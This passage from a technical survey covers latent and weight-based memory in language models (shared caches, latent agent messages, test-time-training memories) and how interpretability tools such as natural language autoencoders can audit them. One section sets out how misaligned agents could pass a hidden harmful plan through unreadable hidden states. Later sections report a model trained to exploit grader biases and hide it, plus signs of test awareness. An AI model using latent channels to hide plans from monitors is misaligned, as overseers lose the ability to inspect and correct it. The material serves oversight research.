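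To check that the latent thoughts were meaningful, Zou and colleagues compared them with the vectors from text agents' answers to 300 medical questions. The two sets occupied nearly the same region of the vector space, and the latent thoughts covered most of the area covered by the text. This suggests that the vectors aren't random, but it doesn't show what any one of them means. Zou and colleagues also built a "debug mode" that converts latent thoughts into text, though its output needs the same checks as any other verbaliser's.

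The latent steps in LatentMAS involve no random choice of words, so an auditor who has the question, the instructions and the weights can rerun the team and get the same vectors, apart from small hardware differences. The auditor can also change the question or one agent's instructions and see what happens to the answer.

### Cache-to-Cache and Interlat

LatentMAS passes a cache between copies of the same model. In Cache-to-Cache, described by Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, two different models read the same question, and a trained network called a fuser adds information from one model's cache to the other's:

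new cache = receiver's cache + fuser( receiver's cache, sharer's cache )

Each layer has its own fuser, with a gate that can switch it off. Both models stay frozen while the fusers learn from 500,000 examples. In the text baseline, the sharer writes an analysis of the question and the receiver reads it before answering.

Across three sharers, Cache-to-Cache scored 3.1 to 5.4 points higher on average than text communication. In one timed comparison, fusing the caches took 0.45 seconds in total, while text communication took 1.6 seconds because the sharer had to write 80 tokens.

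Cache-to-Cache had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained, while the text baseline used the models without further training. Fu and colleagues ran two controls that help separate the effect of training from other causes. This table shows averages across their four tests, with Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver and Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sharer.

| Set-up | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0 |
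| Receiver alone, fine-tuned on the same data | 41.5 |
| Receiver with text from the sharer | 42.6 |
| Receiver's cache fused with that of an identical model | 46.4 |
| Receiver's cache fused with the sharer's | 48.0 |

Fusing a model's cache with that of an identical model brings most of the improvement, even though it provides no outside knowledge. Using a different model as the sharer adds only 1.5 points. Much of the gain over text therefore seems to come from the trained fusers and the extra processing rather than from a richer message between the models.

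Fu and colleagues measured the effective rank of the fused caches, which is roughly the number of independent directions the vectors use. It rose from 388 to 395 for keys and from 532 to 560 for values. They interpret the increase as a sign of added meaning, but adding noise could also raise the rank. They also note that a sharer can mislead a receiver into a wrong answer. They suggest that sending caches could improve privacy because the models exchange no explicit text, but anyone with the right weights can recover the text from an ordinary KV cache.

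*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Interlat, in which an agent sends its model's last hidden states as the message. A further trained step can compress these states. Interlat outperformed single agents and a fine-tuned baseline that reasons in text, including when the agents were different models. Compression made it up to 24 times faster while keeping performance competitive. Du and colleagues describe the work as a feasibility study.

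### A harmful plan that nobody can read

Passing vectors between agents worries some people who study AI risk. The forum post *Persistent Latent Misalignment, a new dimension of misalignment?* sets out the concern in response to LatentMAS. When agents exchange text, a model that forms a plan against its users' interests must either write the plan where others can read it or hide it in innocent-looking words. When agents exchange hidden states, the plan can pass to the next agent without anyone seeing it. The plan might grow as agents pass it on, or it might break down or correct itself. According to the post, there is no known study of how stable latent thoughts are over very long periods.

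Latent thoughts easily have enough room for such a plan. Zou and colleagues assume that each of a hidden vector's d coordinates can independently take one of three values, giving 3^d possible vectors. Expressing one of them in words would take d · log 3 / log V tokens, where V is the vocabulary size. For Qwen3-4B, this is about 236 tokens per latent step, so 40 steps could hold as much as about 9,400 tokens of text. Real latent thoughts may carry much less, but a harmful plan could be as short as one sentence.

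The way LatentMAS transfers memory also makes it plausible that a plan could persist. According to *SkillMem* (2026), which builds on LatentMAS, the cache that an agent passes on contains the context from earlier agents as well as its own additions. The system copies old entries without rewriting them, so the first agent's entries reach the last agent intact. For the plan to grow, later agents would have to build on it in their own latent thoughts. Systems that repeatedly rewrite their memory are more prone to drift, which could distort a harmful plan as easily as a useful one.

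Deleted text can keep influencing a model through later cache entries. Fu and colleagues gave a model worked examples followed by a question, then deleted the cache entries for the examples and kept only those for the question. Accuracy was 58.4% without examples, 63.4% with them, and 62.3% after the deletion, so the entries for the question preserved nearly four-fifths of the benefit. A deleted harmful instruction could presumably keep influencing a model in the same way.

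According to the post, a further danger is that LatentMAS has no training signal to stabilise what agents pass on. The lack of training is also partly reassuring, because nothing has rewarded these agents for hiding information from a monitor. But it means that Belrose's argument for optimism doesn't cover the hand-over, because gradient descent never acts on messages between LatentMAS agents. In systems that train the hand-over, such as Cache-to-Cache, gradient descent does act on the messages, but the training rewards correct answers rather than openness.

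The plan would also have to last beyond a single question. In these tests, a LatentMAS team of four agents finishes with a written answer and doesn't need to keep anything for the next question. The risk would be greater if an operator saved the caches and loaded them into later tasks, as in some proposed cache-based memory designs.

The post predicts that leading AI companies will almost certainly adopt the technique if its performance gains are as large as claimed. The accuracy gains over text are small, so the incentive would come mostly from speed and cost. Before adopting it, a company could plant a harmless instruction in one agent's prompt, delete the text and its cache entries, and count how many hand-overs pass before the instruction stops affecting the answers.

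## Memory that changes its own weights while running

The latent memories described so far hold vectors for a network to read. In another family of designs, the memory is itself a small network inside the larger model. The model stores a token by training that network on it:

W_new = W − η ∇L(W; token)

W stands for the small network's weights. L is a loss that measures how badly the network handles the token, ∇L is the gradient of that loss, and η sets the size of the training step. To read the memory, the model runs the small network on a query and uses the output. The memory stays the same size however much text the model processes.

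*Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) gives the usual terms, "fast weights" for the numbers that change with each text and "slow weights" for the rest of the model's numbers, which stay fixed after training.

### Two items in one matrix

A very small example shows what this kind of storage does. The memory is a 2 × 2 matrix W that starts at zero, and the loss is ½|Wk − v|², so training pushes W to return the value v when given the key k. With η = 1, each step is

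W_new = W + (v − Wk) kᵀ

| Step | Rows of W | Returned for key (1, 0) | Returned for key (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) and (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Store (0, 1) under (1, 0) | (0, 0) and (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.6) |
| Store (1, 0) under (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) and (0.64, −0.48) | (0.6, 0.64) | (1, 0) |

The second key returns its value correctly, but the first now returns (0.6, 0.64) instead of (0, 1). The keys overlap, so the second write also changed what the first key returns. Keys at right angles to each other wouldn't interfere, but if each key has d numbers, at most d keys can be at right angles, and a long text has far more tokens than that.

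Even in this small case, nobody can tell from the matrix alone which pair of items was stored, because storing (0.6, 0.64) under (1, 0) and (0.8, −0.48) under (0, 1) would produce the same matrix.

Removing an item is also awkward. Subtracting the first write takes 1 off the bottom-left entry, but the second key then returns (1, −0.6) instead of (1, 0), because the second write included a correction for the first item and that correction is still there. To remove the first item cleanly, the operator has to start again from zero and store only the second item, which requires its original key and value.

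### Test-time training layers

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, built this kind of memory into language models as a replacement for attention. Their test-time training (TTT) layer computes a key, a value and a query from each token's vector x, using three learned matrices:

L(W; x) = | f(θ_K x; W) − θ_V x |²  and  output = f(θ_Q x; W)

Here f is the small network. The design has two training loops. The inner loop changes W while the model reads. The outer loop is ordinary training before release, which sets the three matrices, the starting weights W₀ and the rest of the model. Developers therefore train how the memory learns, but its contents come from the text the model reads later.

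Taking one step per token is slow because each gradient depends on the weights from the previous step. Sun and colleagues instead compute the gradients for 16 tokens at a time. They tried two versions of f. TTT-Linear uses a single matrix, and TTT-MLP uses a two-layer MLP (multi-layer perceptron, the part of a transformer block that processes each token's vector separately).

The experiments compared TTT models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters with a transformer and with Mamba, a recurrent model, which compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size state. They measured perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. With 2,000 tokens of context, TTT-Linear was about level with both the transformer and Mamba. With 8,000, both TTT versions beat Mamba for the same amount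 of computation. On text from books, the TTT models kept improving up to 32,000 tokens, while Mamba stopped improving after 16,000. TTT-MLP made better use of long contexts than TTT-Linear, but it was slow because it moves so much data in and out of the chip's memory.

An ablation in the same paper started from a simpler layer with a perplexity of 15.23 and added components until perplexity fell to 11.09. The largest single improvement, 1.70, came from computing gradients from weights updated every 16 tokens instead of computing them all from the starting weights. In the simpler layer, a write doesn't depend on what the memory already holds. This change made later writes depend on earlier ones, which is why removal by subtraction failed in the example.

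### Titans and its successors

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, a paper from Google, add momentum and forgetting. In slightly simplified notation, the memory M changes as follows:

S_t = β_t S_{t−1} − η_t ∇L(M_{t−1}; x_t)

M_t = (1 − α_t) M_{t−1} + S_t

Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient "surprise", because it is large when the memory's prediction is far from what arrived. Important details often follow a surprising moment, so the momentum term β_t carries some of the surprise over to the next tokens. The forgetting term α_t shrinks everything already stored. At 0 it keeps the old contents, and at 1 it clears them. If α_t stayed at 0.001, a write would shrink to 37% of its original size after 1,000 tokens and to less than 1% after 5,000. But the model computes all three coefficients from the current token, so a passage can affect both what the memory adds and how long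 earlier material lasts.

Titans combines this memory with attention over a limited window. It also starts every input with a few learned vectors, which stay fixed after training and work much like a soft prompt. The memory can supply extra context, pass its output through a gate, or act as a separate layer.

The largest models had 760 million parameters. On Wikipedia text, the memory without attention had a perplexity of 20.0, compared with 25.2 for a transformer and 21.2 for Gated DeltaNet, a strong recurrent model. The difference was much larger on needle-in-a-haystack tests, where the model must find one planted detail in a long text. On the hardest version at 16,000 tokens, Mamba2, DeltaNet and the earlier TTT layer all scored zero, while the memory alone scored 81% and the extra-context version scored 95%.

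Removing the forgetting mechanism lowered accuracy on a long-context test from 93% to 86%, about as much as replacing the deep memory with a single matrix did.

According to the abstract, Titans can handle more than 2 million tokens, but the published needle-in-a-haystack scores stop at 16,000. The evidence for longer texts comes from BABILong, a benchmark that requires reasoning across facts scattered through very long documents. After fine-tuning, Titans beat much larger models on it, including GPT-4. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, confirmed that the memory recovers some of the performance lost by splitting a text into chunks. It also found that updating the memory while keeping the rest of the model frozen wasn't enough for meaningful learning at test time.

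The same group has since published several successors. *It's All Connected* (2025) presents a general framework, MIRAS, and three new models. *ATLAS* (2025) argues that earlier designs memorise individual tokens without their context because they update on one token at a time. Atlas instead fits the memory to a window of recent tokens and uses a more sophisticated optimiser. *Nested Learning* (2025) introduces Hope, which includes a version of Titans that generates its own keys. Hope joins this to a series of memory blocks that update at different frequencies, and the slower blocks are meant to hold more persistent knowledge.

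### TTT-E2E

TTT layers and Titans train their memory to return values from keys, as a stand-in for predicting text. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes TTT-E2E, which trains the memory directly on next-token prediction.

1. Attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens.
2. After every 1,000 tokens, the model compares its predictions with the tokens that actually came.
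3. It takes a gradient step on the MLPs in the last quarter of its blocks.
4. Each of those blocks also has a second MLP that never changes, which protects what the model learned before release.
5. When the model writes text, it trains on its own output in the same way, once 1,000 new tokens have accumulated.

The outer loop chooses the starting weights W₀ to minimise

(1/T) Σ ℓ_t(W_{t−1})

where ℓ_t is the prediction loss on token t and W_{t−1} is what W₀ has become after the updates so far. Ordinary training would use ℓ_t(W₀) throughout, which gives a model that works well before any updates but may not improve much with them. The outer loop has to differentiate through the update steps themselves, which means computing gradients of gradients.

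The main experiment used models with 3 billion parameters and contexts from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The six baselines were full attention, sliding-window attention, a mixture of the two, Mamba 2, Gated DeltaNet and an earlier TTT design. TTT-E2E had a lower loss than full attention at every length, while the recurrent baselines fell behind as texts grew longer. Most of TTT-E2E's advantage over full attention came from early tokens, when there was little to remember, and their losses were almost equal near the end of a text. At 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E was also 2.7 times as fast as full attention.

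The amount of storage mattered. In a 24-layer model, updating one or three layers wasn't enough to keep pace with full attention on longer texts. Updating six was enough, and updating twelve helped only a little more.

A model can have a low loss even if its memory can't return a particular fact. The next table gives the share of planted passkeys that each model found. The second column is the fraction of the text that fits inside the 8,000-token attention window.

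| Context length | Text inside the window | Sliding window only | TTT-E2E | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 50% | 50% | 46% | 100% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 26% | 24% | 100% |
| 64,000 | 12.5% | 13% | 13% | 100% |
| 128,000 | 6.25% | 7% | 6% | 99% |

TTT-E2E found about as many passkeys as it would have found with the window alone. The updated weights evidently helped the model predict text, but they helped it recover almost none of the passkeys that had left the window.

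Lack of space can't be the reason. In the 760-million-parameter version, the memory has 88 million numbers, or 1.4 billion bits at 16 bits each, whereas 128,000 tokens need about 2 million bits. The weights may still hold a trace of the passkey in a form the model doesn't use. If an auditor asks the model for a password and gets no answer, that is poor evidence that the password is no longer in the weights.

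These results are hard to reconcile with those in the Titans paper, where Titans found 98% of passkeys at 16,000 tokens. Tandon and colleagues say Titans is built similarly to their earlier-TTT baseline, which found 43% at that length, but they didn't test Titans itself.

### Adding this memory to existing models

Most of these designs require developers to train a new model. Several papers from 2026 try to avoid that. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, use a matrix that the model already has, the last one in its MLP blocks. After each chunk of text, the system adds

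ΔW = η Σ v̂_t z_tᵀ

to that matrix. Here z_t is the MLP's internal activation at token t, and v̂_t is a target built from the vectors of nearby tokens, including the next one. If a phrase comes up again, the change should make its continuation more likely. Chunks of 512 to 1,024 tokens worked best. With some further training, the method improved a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on contexts of up to 128,000 tokens.

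*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) uses the model's own next hidden vector as the target. On RULER, a set of long-context tests, the method raised the scores of four released models by 2.9 to 4.1 points, averaged over contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. *Select-TTT* (2026) builds on the in-place method and makes the updates selective, depending on the query.

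The gains over simpler recurrent memories are less clear. *Modular TTT* (2026) tested which components of these designs help consistently. Its best combination performed about as well as Gated DeltaNet at 410 million and 1.45 billion parameters.

No company appears to have announced a commercial service that runs Titans or TTT-E2E. Yu Sun, a co-author of the TTT-E2E paper, told VentureBeat that such models could run on standard infrastructure today, although the outer loop makes training slower and more complicated. Tandon and colleagues note that developers have tested a simpler relative, Gated DeltaNet, at large scale in a model called Kimi Linear. Gated DeltaNet adds forgetting to DeltaNet, which is a TTT layer in which f is a single matrix with no extras.

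### When the contents are a sum of products

Some of these memories have a form that is easy to write down. Sun and colleagues prove that if f is a single matrix, W₀ is zero, η is ½ and the layer computes every gradient from W₀, then

W_t = Σ v_s k_sᵀ  and  output = Σ v_s (k_s · q)

This additive rule is linear attention, which is attention without the step that turns matches into proportions, and it is the blended memory that Zahn, Beton and Chana analysed. Each item adds the product of its value and key, so an operator who kept both can subtract that product exactly. The items still interfere when the model reads them, so in the earlier example the rule would return (0.6, 1) for the first key and (1, 0.6) for the second.

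With the error-correcting rule from the example, the matrix is still a sum of products, but each product contains the error v − Wk instead of the value, and that error depends on everything stored before.

A deeper memory complicates the keys as well. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, show that if the last layer of the small network is linear and has no bias term, the output after t tokens is

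output = φ_now(q) · ( W₀ + Σ φ_s(k_s)ᵀ g_s )

Here φ is what the inner layers compute, and g_s is the part the loss contributes. The sum looks much like linear attention, but φ_s is the inner network when the model stored item s, while φ_now is the network at reading time. Training has changed the inner layers in between, so a key from token 3 may produce quite different features at token 10,000 and match another item better. To list the contents, an auditor would need the inner layers as they were at every write.

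Updating only the last layer avoids this because φ then stays fixed, which makes the design easier to analyse. When Liu and colleagues tried this change on LaCT, the large-chunk design from *Test-Time Training Done Right*, perplexity fell from 16.43 to 15.93 and the layer ran more than twice as fast. Reducing LaCT to plain linear attention raised its perplexity to 16.80. Liu and colleagues expect their analysis to apply to Titans and Atlas but haven't tested it on them. The analysis excludes methods such as TTT-E2E that train on the final prediction.

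The paper also argues that these layers don't memorise key-value pairs. Retraining LaCT with the sign of every update reversed made the memory worse at returning the right values, but perplexity improved slightly, to 16.19. Using keys in place of queries made no real difference. Extra training steps at test time made the memory fit its key-value pairs better but made the model's predictions worse.

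*Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (Hu, 2026) shows that the reversed-sign result is weaker evidence than it seems. For losses like LaCT's, a memory that stores every value with its sign flipped, followed by a layer that flips it back, computes exactly the same outputs. Retraining can produce this arrangement, so similar performance doesn't show that nothing is stored. But because of this symmetry, an auditor can't interpret the stored values without the layers that read them. The other two results don't depend on the symmetry and still give reason to doubt that the memory works as a simple lookup.

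### Telling memory from weights

A memory made of weights can look like another part of the model. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether the memory keeps changing after training, what changes it, for whom, and how someone can undo the change. The table compares these designs with ordinary weights and two kinds of lookup table.

| Store | What changes it | When | Separate copy per session? | How to reset it | How to remove one item |
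|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weights | The developer's training | Before release | No | Reload an earlier version | No simple method |
| Memory layers and Engram | The developer's training | Before release | No | Reload an earlier version | Erase its rows, which other items may share |
| Linear attention | A fixed rule applied to the text | While reading | Yes | Restore the starting values | Subtract its product, given the key and value |
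| TTT layers, Titans and TTT-E2E | A fixed rule applied to the text | While reading | Yes | Restore the starting weights | Replay the text without it |
| In-place updates | A fixed rule applied to the text | While reading | If the operator keeps each session's changes apart | Restore the original matrix | Replay the text without it |

The subtraction in the third row removes the item from only one layer. As with a KV cache, later tokens have already used the item, so removing it completely requires editing the text and reprocessing the edited text.

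Memory layers are tables of keys and values inside a model. In *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024), a layer compares its query with several million keys, picks the few closest, and adds up their values, with closer matches counting more. This resembles a vector store, but the keys and values are weights, learned in training and unchanged by what a user types. They may still be easier to edit than other weights because, as *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) explains, training on one input changes only the few slots that the input selects.

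*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) introduces Engram, which chooses its rows from the text alone. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), Engram first merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters. A fixed formula, called a hash, then turns each short run of recent tokens into row numbers. The model fetches those rows, and a gate reduces their effect when they don't fit the context. The gates tend to open for names and set phrases.

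The released model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* has 196 billion Engram parameters in two modules. Each module has 24 tables, eight each for runs of two, three and four tokens, and each table has about 16 million rows of 256 numbers.

Anyone with the hash formula can list the rows that a sentence will fetch without running the model, which none of the other neural stores allows. The list doesn't show what the rows contribute, and erasing a row can have side effects because different phrases can share it. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion pairs, or about 600 for every row of a table, although most pairs never occur in real text. Using eight tables helps, because two phrases that share a row in one table will usually have different rows in the others. In a Qwen model with Engram, a further step mixes the fetched values with those from up to nine tokens earlier, so their effects are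 harder to trace than in DeepSeek's version.

The risks of a memory that changes at run time depend largely on what the operator does with the changed weights when a session ends. Sun told VentureBeat to think of TTT-E2E as "an RNN with a huge hidden state" (an RNN is a recurrent neural network), and argued that a company comfortable with deploying transformers or RNNs should find it comparably stable. This is reasonable if every session starts from the same initial weights, W₀, because testers can study W₀ and the update rule before release. If the operator saves the changed weights for a customer's next session, the model gradually drifts from the one testers studied. If the operator also pools changes from many customers, the memory becomes a shared set of weights that keeps training after release, and removing one customer's data becomes much harder. A design like Hope, whose blocks update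 at different speeds, could reset some blocks after each session and keep the changes in others.

In all the run-time designs in the table, a fixed rule changes the weights, although the text that TTT-E2E trains on can include the model's own output. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) instead studies a model that reasons about its own weights and edits them without using gradients, including to repair a damaged copy of itself. The model works out each edit as it goes, so the developer can't inspect the update rule in advance.

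### Attempts to read the updated parameters

Very few researchers seem to have tried to interpret what these memories contain after an update. Hu's study comes closest. Hu measured the gradients in three released TTT models, then altered the updates in the two TTT-Linear models and tested both on 100,303 tokens of *War and Peace*, resetting the memory every 2,048 tokens. Freezing the memory raised perplexity from 12.8 to 54.2 in the smaller model and from 11.3 to 50.6 in the larger. These models have no attention layers, so freezing the memory removes their main way of carrying information from one token to the next.

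Hu also removed the part of each update that comes from the memory's own current prediction, which in the example is the part that corrects old contents. Perplexity rose by only 2.8–2.9% once the updates were rescaled to their original size. The models depended heavily on writing to the memory but much less on this correction, at least for this novel. Hu cautions that the rest of the update still depends on what the memory holds, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of correction from that of writing. The experiment measures how much the writes matter but doesn't decode any of them.

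*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* applies interpretability tools to Engram to examine whether fetching a stored vector for a phrase such as "Diana, Princess of Wales" saves the early layers from having to assemble the phrase's meaning. The stored vectors stay fixed while the model runs.

The mathematics suggests some ways to start, apart from whatever carries over from work on recurrent models. Feng and colleagues use a formula in one of their proofs that could serve as a reading tool for in-place updates. In a simplified model with one block, the stored change ΔW alters the score of each possible next word w by

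e(w) · ΔW z

where e(w) is the word's vector and z is the activation that the current phrase produces. An auditor could enter a phrase such as "the password is" and list the words whose scores ΔW raises most. In a full model, later blocks would transform the result, so the list would be only a guide.

Snapshots of the matrix before and after each batch would also help. In TTT-Linear, the change over one batch is a sum of 16 products, so the difference between two successive snapshots reveals the space that the 16 keys span. If keys have many more than 16 numbers, the key of a wrong token will usually fall outside that space. An auditor could then test candidate tokens much as the matching attack does on a KV cache, although keys in deeper layers also depend on the earlier text. The operator would have to save the snapshots, because the final matrix alone mixes every batch together.

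## Which interpretability methods carry over, and how stores compare with weights

Researchers mostly don't know how to read a model's weights, although asking whether a store is as hard to read as weights implies that they do. Probes, sparse autoencoders, activation patching and verbalisers all work on activations. A store that resembles activations is therefore easier to study with today's tools than one that resembles weights.

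Most stores resemble activations. Cached keys and values are computed from hidden vectors by one matrix multiplication, and latent thoughts are lightly transformed hidden vectors. Soft prompts and compression tokens enter the model where word vectors would. An embedding is the final output of a separate model.

Test-time-updated memory is the exception, because its contents are parameters. The survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) describes in-place updates, where the memory occupies a matrix in the model's own feed-forward layers. The contents also blend together, as they do in ordinary weights, and *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) points out that a purely additive memory never removes anything. But the memory's output is still an activation, so a researcher can query the memory and probe the vector it returns. This reveals one answer at a time but doesn't list what the memory holds.

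An interpretability method can fail on a vector that looks like an activation if the vector comes from another kind of network or if no ordinary text would produce it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that researchers developed many current methods specifically for the hidden vectors, MLPs and attention layers of transformers.

### What each method requires

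Circuit analysis traces how particular components, such as attention heads, produce a particular behaviour. It is slow, so it is useful only if the network stays the same. It therefore suits the fixed parts of a memory system, including the encoder that writes embeddings and the rule that updates a fast-weight memory. The memory's contents, however, may change before anyone finishes analysing them.

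Training a probe requires labelled examples of the kind of vector it will read. For most stores, operators can make these by storing texts with known properties. To build a probe that detects medical information, an operator could store a thousand notes that mention an illness and a thousand that don't, then train a classifier on the resulting vectors. The probe becomes unreliable when the operator replaces the model that writes the vectors.

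Sparse autoencoders need no labels, but they need far more vectors. The one for SimLM was trained on millions of passages, far more than a personal assistant's memory is likely to hold, so the operator has to train on public text and assume that private notes produce similar vectors. That assumption is reasonable for embeddings and ordinary caches but doubtful for a Cartridge, because gradient descent has adjusted its keys and values for a single document.

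Activation patching requires a comparable vector to swap in and the ability to rerun the model. It suits stores with separate entries, because anyone who runs the system can swap one entry for another and compare the answers.

Verbalisers need input vectors similar to those they were trained on. The verbalisers in *Activation Oracles* accept hidden vectors from any layer, differences between hidden vectors, and sparse autoencoder feature directions. Cached keys and values are not among these listed inputs.

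In the table, "tested" means researchers have published a trial on that kind of store. "Plausible" means the store seems to meet the method's requirements, but no trial appears to exist. "Untested" means no trial appears to exist and the store may not meet the requirements.

| Store | Circuit analysis | Probes | Sparse autoencoders | Activation patching | Verbalisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Tested in part, on the encoder | Tested | Tested | Tested in part, on the encoder | Tested, in the form of inverters |
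| Cached attention states | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Tested | Plausible |
| Soft prompts and compression tokens | Untested | Untested | Untested | Tested | Tested on soft prompts |
| Latent memory modules | Untested | Plausible | Plausible | Tested in part | Plausible |
| Test-time-updated memory | Tested in part | Untested | Untested | Tested in part | Untested |

In the partial patching tests in the last two rows, the Memorilla team replaced all the documents with noise, and Hu froze or altered every update to the TTT layers, so neither test isolated a single memory. The table omits OpenAI's compaction items because nobody outside the company can say which row they belong in.

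### How a natural language autoencoder works

The verbalisers with the most published testing are natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to study.

1. Run the original model on some text and take the hidden vector h at one token and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way up.
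2. Put h into a fixed prompt for the first copy, the verbaliser, in the place of one word's vector. The verbaliser writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give only the description to the second copy, the reconstructor, which ends at the layer h came from. It produces a guess at the original vector.
4. Reward the verbaliser according to how close the guess is to h, and train the reconstructor to guess better.

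Both copies are therefore working to reduce

loss = E[ |h − AR(z)|² ]

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average vector and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. Their NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A copy that has not been trained on hidden vectors in place of words writes nonsense about them. The researchers therefore ask Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage, and begin by training both copies on its summaries. This alone brings the score to 0.3 or 0.4. During the main training, a penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting away from ordinary language.

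The reward doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. In early experiments without the summaries, some verbalisers began producing garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. Redwood Research's standard for readable intermediate steps excludes text that training has strongly optimised to encode a model's hidden states, so a developer couldn't meet it by storing NLA descriptions in place of vectors.

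NLAs need no labels and no question from the user. An auditor who opens an unfamiliar store without a specific suspicion would value this.

### What NLAs have found in audits

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, in one case Russian. In that case, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found examples that paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply.

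Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to detect whether the model suspected that it was being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if the NLA's description of any of them mentioned a test. Among real coding sessions, 4% met this standard. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 sets of tests, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced a suspicion. But in a scenario that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected less suspicion than the model openly expressed. The researchers recommend using the rates only to compare one set of tests with another.

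A harder trial used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the systems that grade AI answers, and to hide that it did so. AI agents investigated the model with different sets of tools. Agents with an NLA could find the root cause without seeing any training data, whereas sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The choice of layer mattered a great deal, as an NLA for a later layer described individual biases but never mentioned the graders.

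NLAs also recover things a model has inferred about a user, such as gender or occupation. Auditors of a cached conversation need this because they can recover its words, but the words don't show what the model concluded from them. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to identify an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age and a book's period. For almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text.

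Descriptions can sometimes be used for editing too. When Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version of the description, and added the difference to the model's activation. The rhyme changed about half the time. Someone might edit a stored vector the same way, but that success rate is too low for deleting a customer's data.

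### Where the descriptions go wrong

NLA descriptions often contain false details. Given a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about the theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more reliable, but recurrence can't be checked in a store with a single vector per item.

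*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) found that the reconstruction score guarantees little about whether a description's individual claims are true. The test used one released NLA, with its reconstructor in place of a human reader. A description from the right conversation matched the activation better than one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent description that differed in one false claim, the original matched better only 60.2% of the time, which is about one and a half standard errors above chance with 35 comparisons. Rewording the descriptions made little difference, so a private code between the NLA's two model copies doesn't explain the failure.

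*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives the underlying reason, which is that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still misdescribe what the activation does. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim in a description separately. An auditor of a memory store may need to find out whether the system kept a particular password, and Denamganaï's test is much closer to that task than the reconstruction score is.

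More training doesn't reliably help. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, NLAs got better at revealing a book's period and the method behind a maths answer early in training, then got worse, even as reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that these facts contribute too little to rebuilding the vector, so the descriptions drop them in favour of facts that contribute more. They reduced false claims by adding a short final stage in which another model checked the descriptions, but when they applied the checks throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

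Predicting a model's behaviour from its activations also looks difficult. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions could show that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor a better design improved the results. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several tools for reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

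A model may be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a hidden trigger that other methods can detect but the model can't describe. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned activation oracles can have blind spots for specific concepts, so an oracle's failure to mention a topic isn't evidence that the topic is absent.

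Because each description takes about 500 tokens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find NLAs impractical for transcripts longer than around 10,000 tokens. A personal assistant that handles 30,000 tokens a day accumulates about 11 million a year, and describing each token at a single layer would take some 5.5 billion tokens of output.

Averaging many activations before describing them reduces computation, but it preserves some kinds of information better than others. When Bazzani and Mossing averaged over longer stretches of text, a secret word became steadily harder to recover because its signal was strong at only one point. Signs that the model had invented a fact became easier to detect until the stretch was as long as the invented passage. In a long cache, averaging would therefore preserve a persistent theme better than a password.

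### Trying a verbaliser on a store

No published study appears to have run an NLA or an activation oracle on a saved memory. In the closest work, InSPEcT and the trained translator produced partly useful descriptions of soft prompts, and LatentMAS has a debug mode that converts latent thoughts into text.

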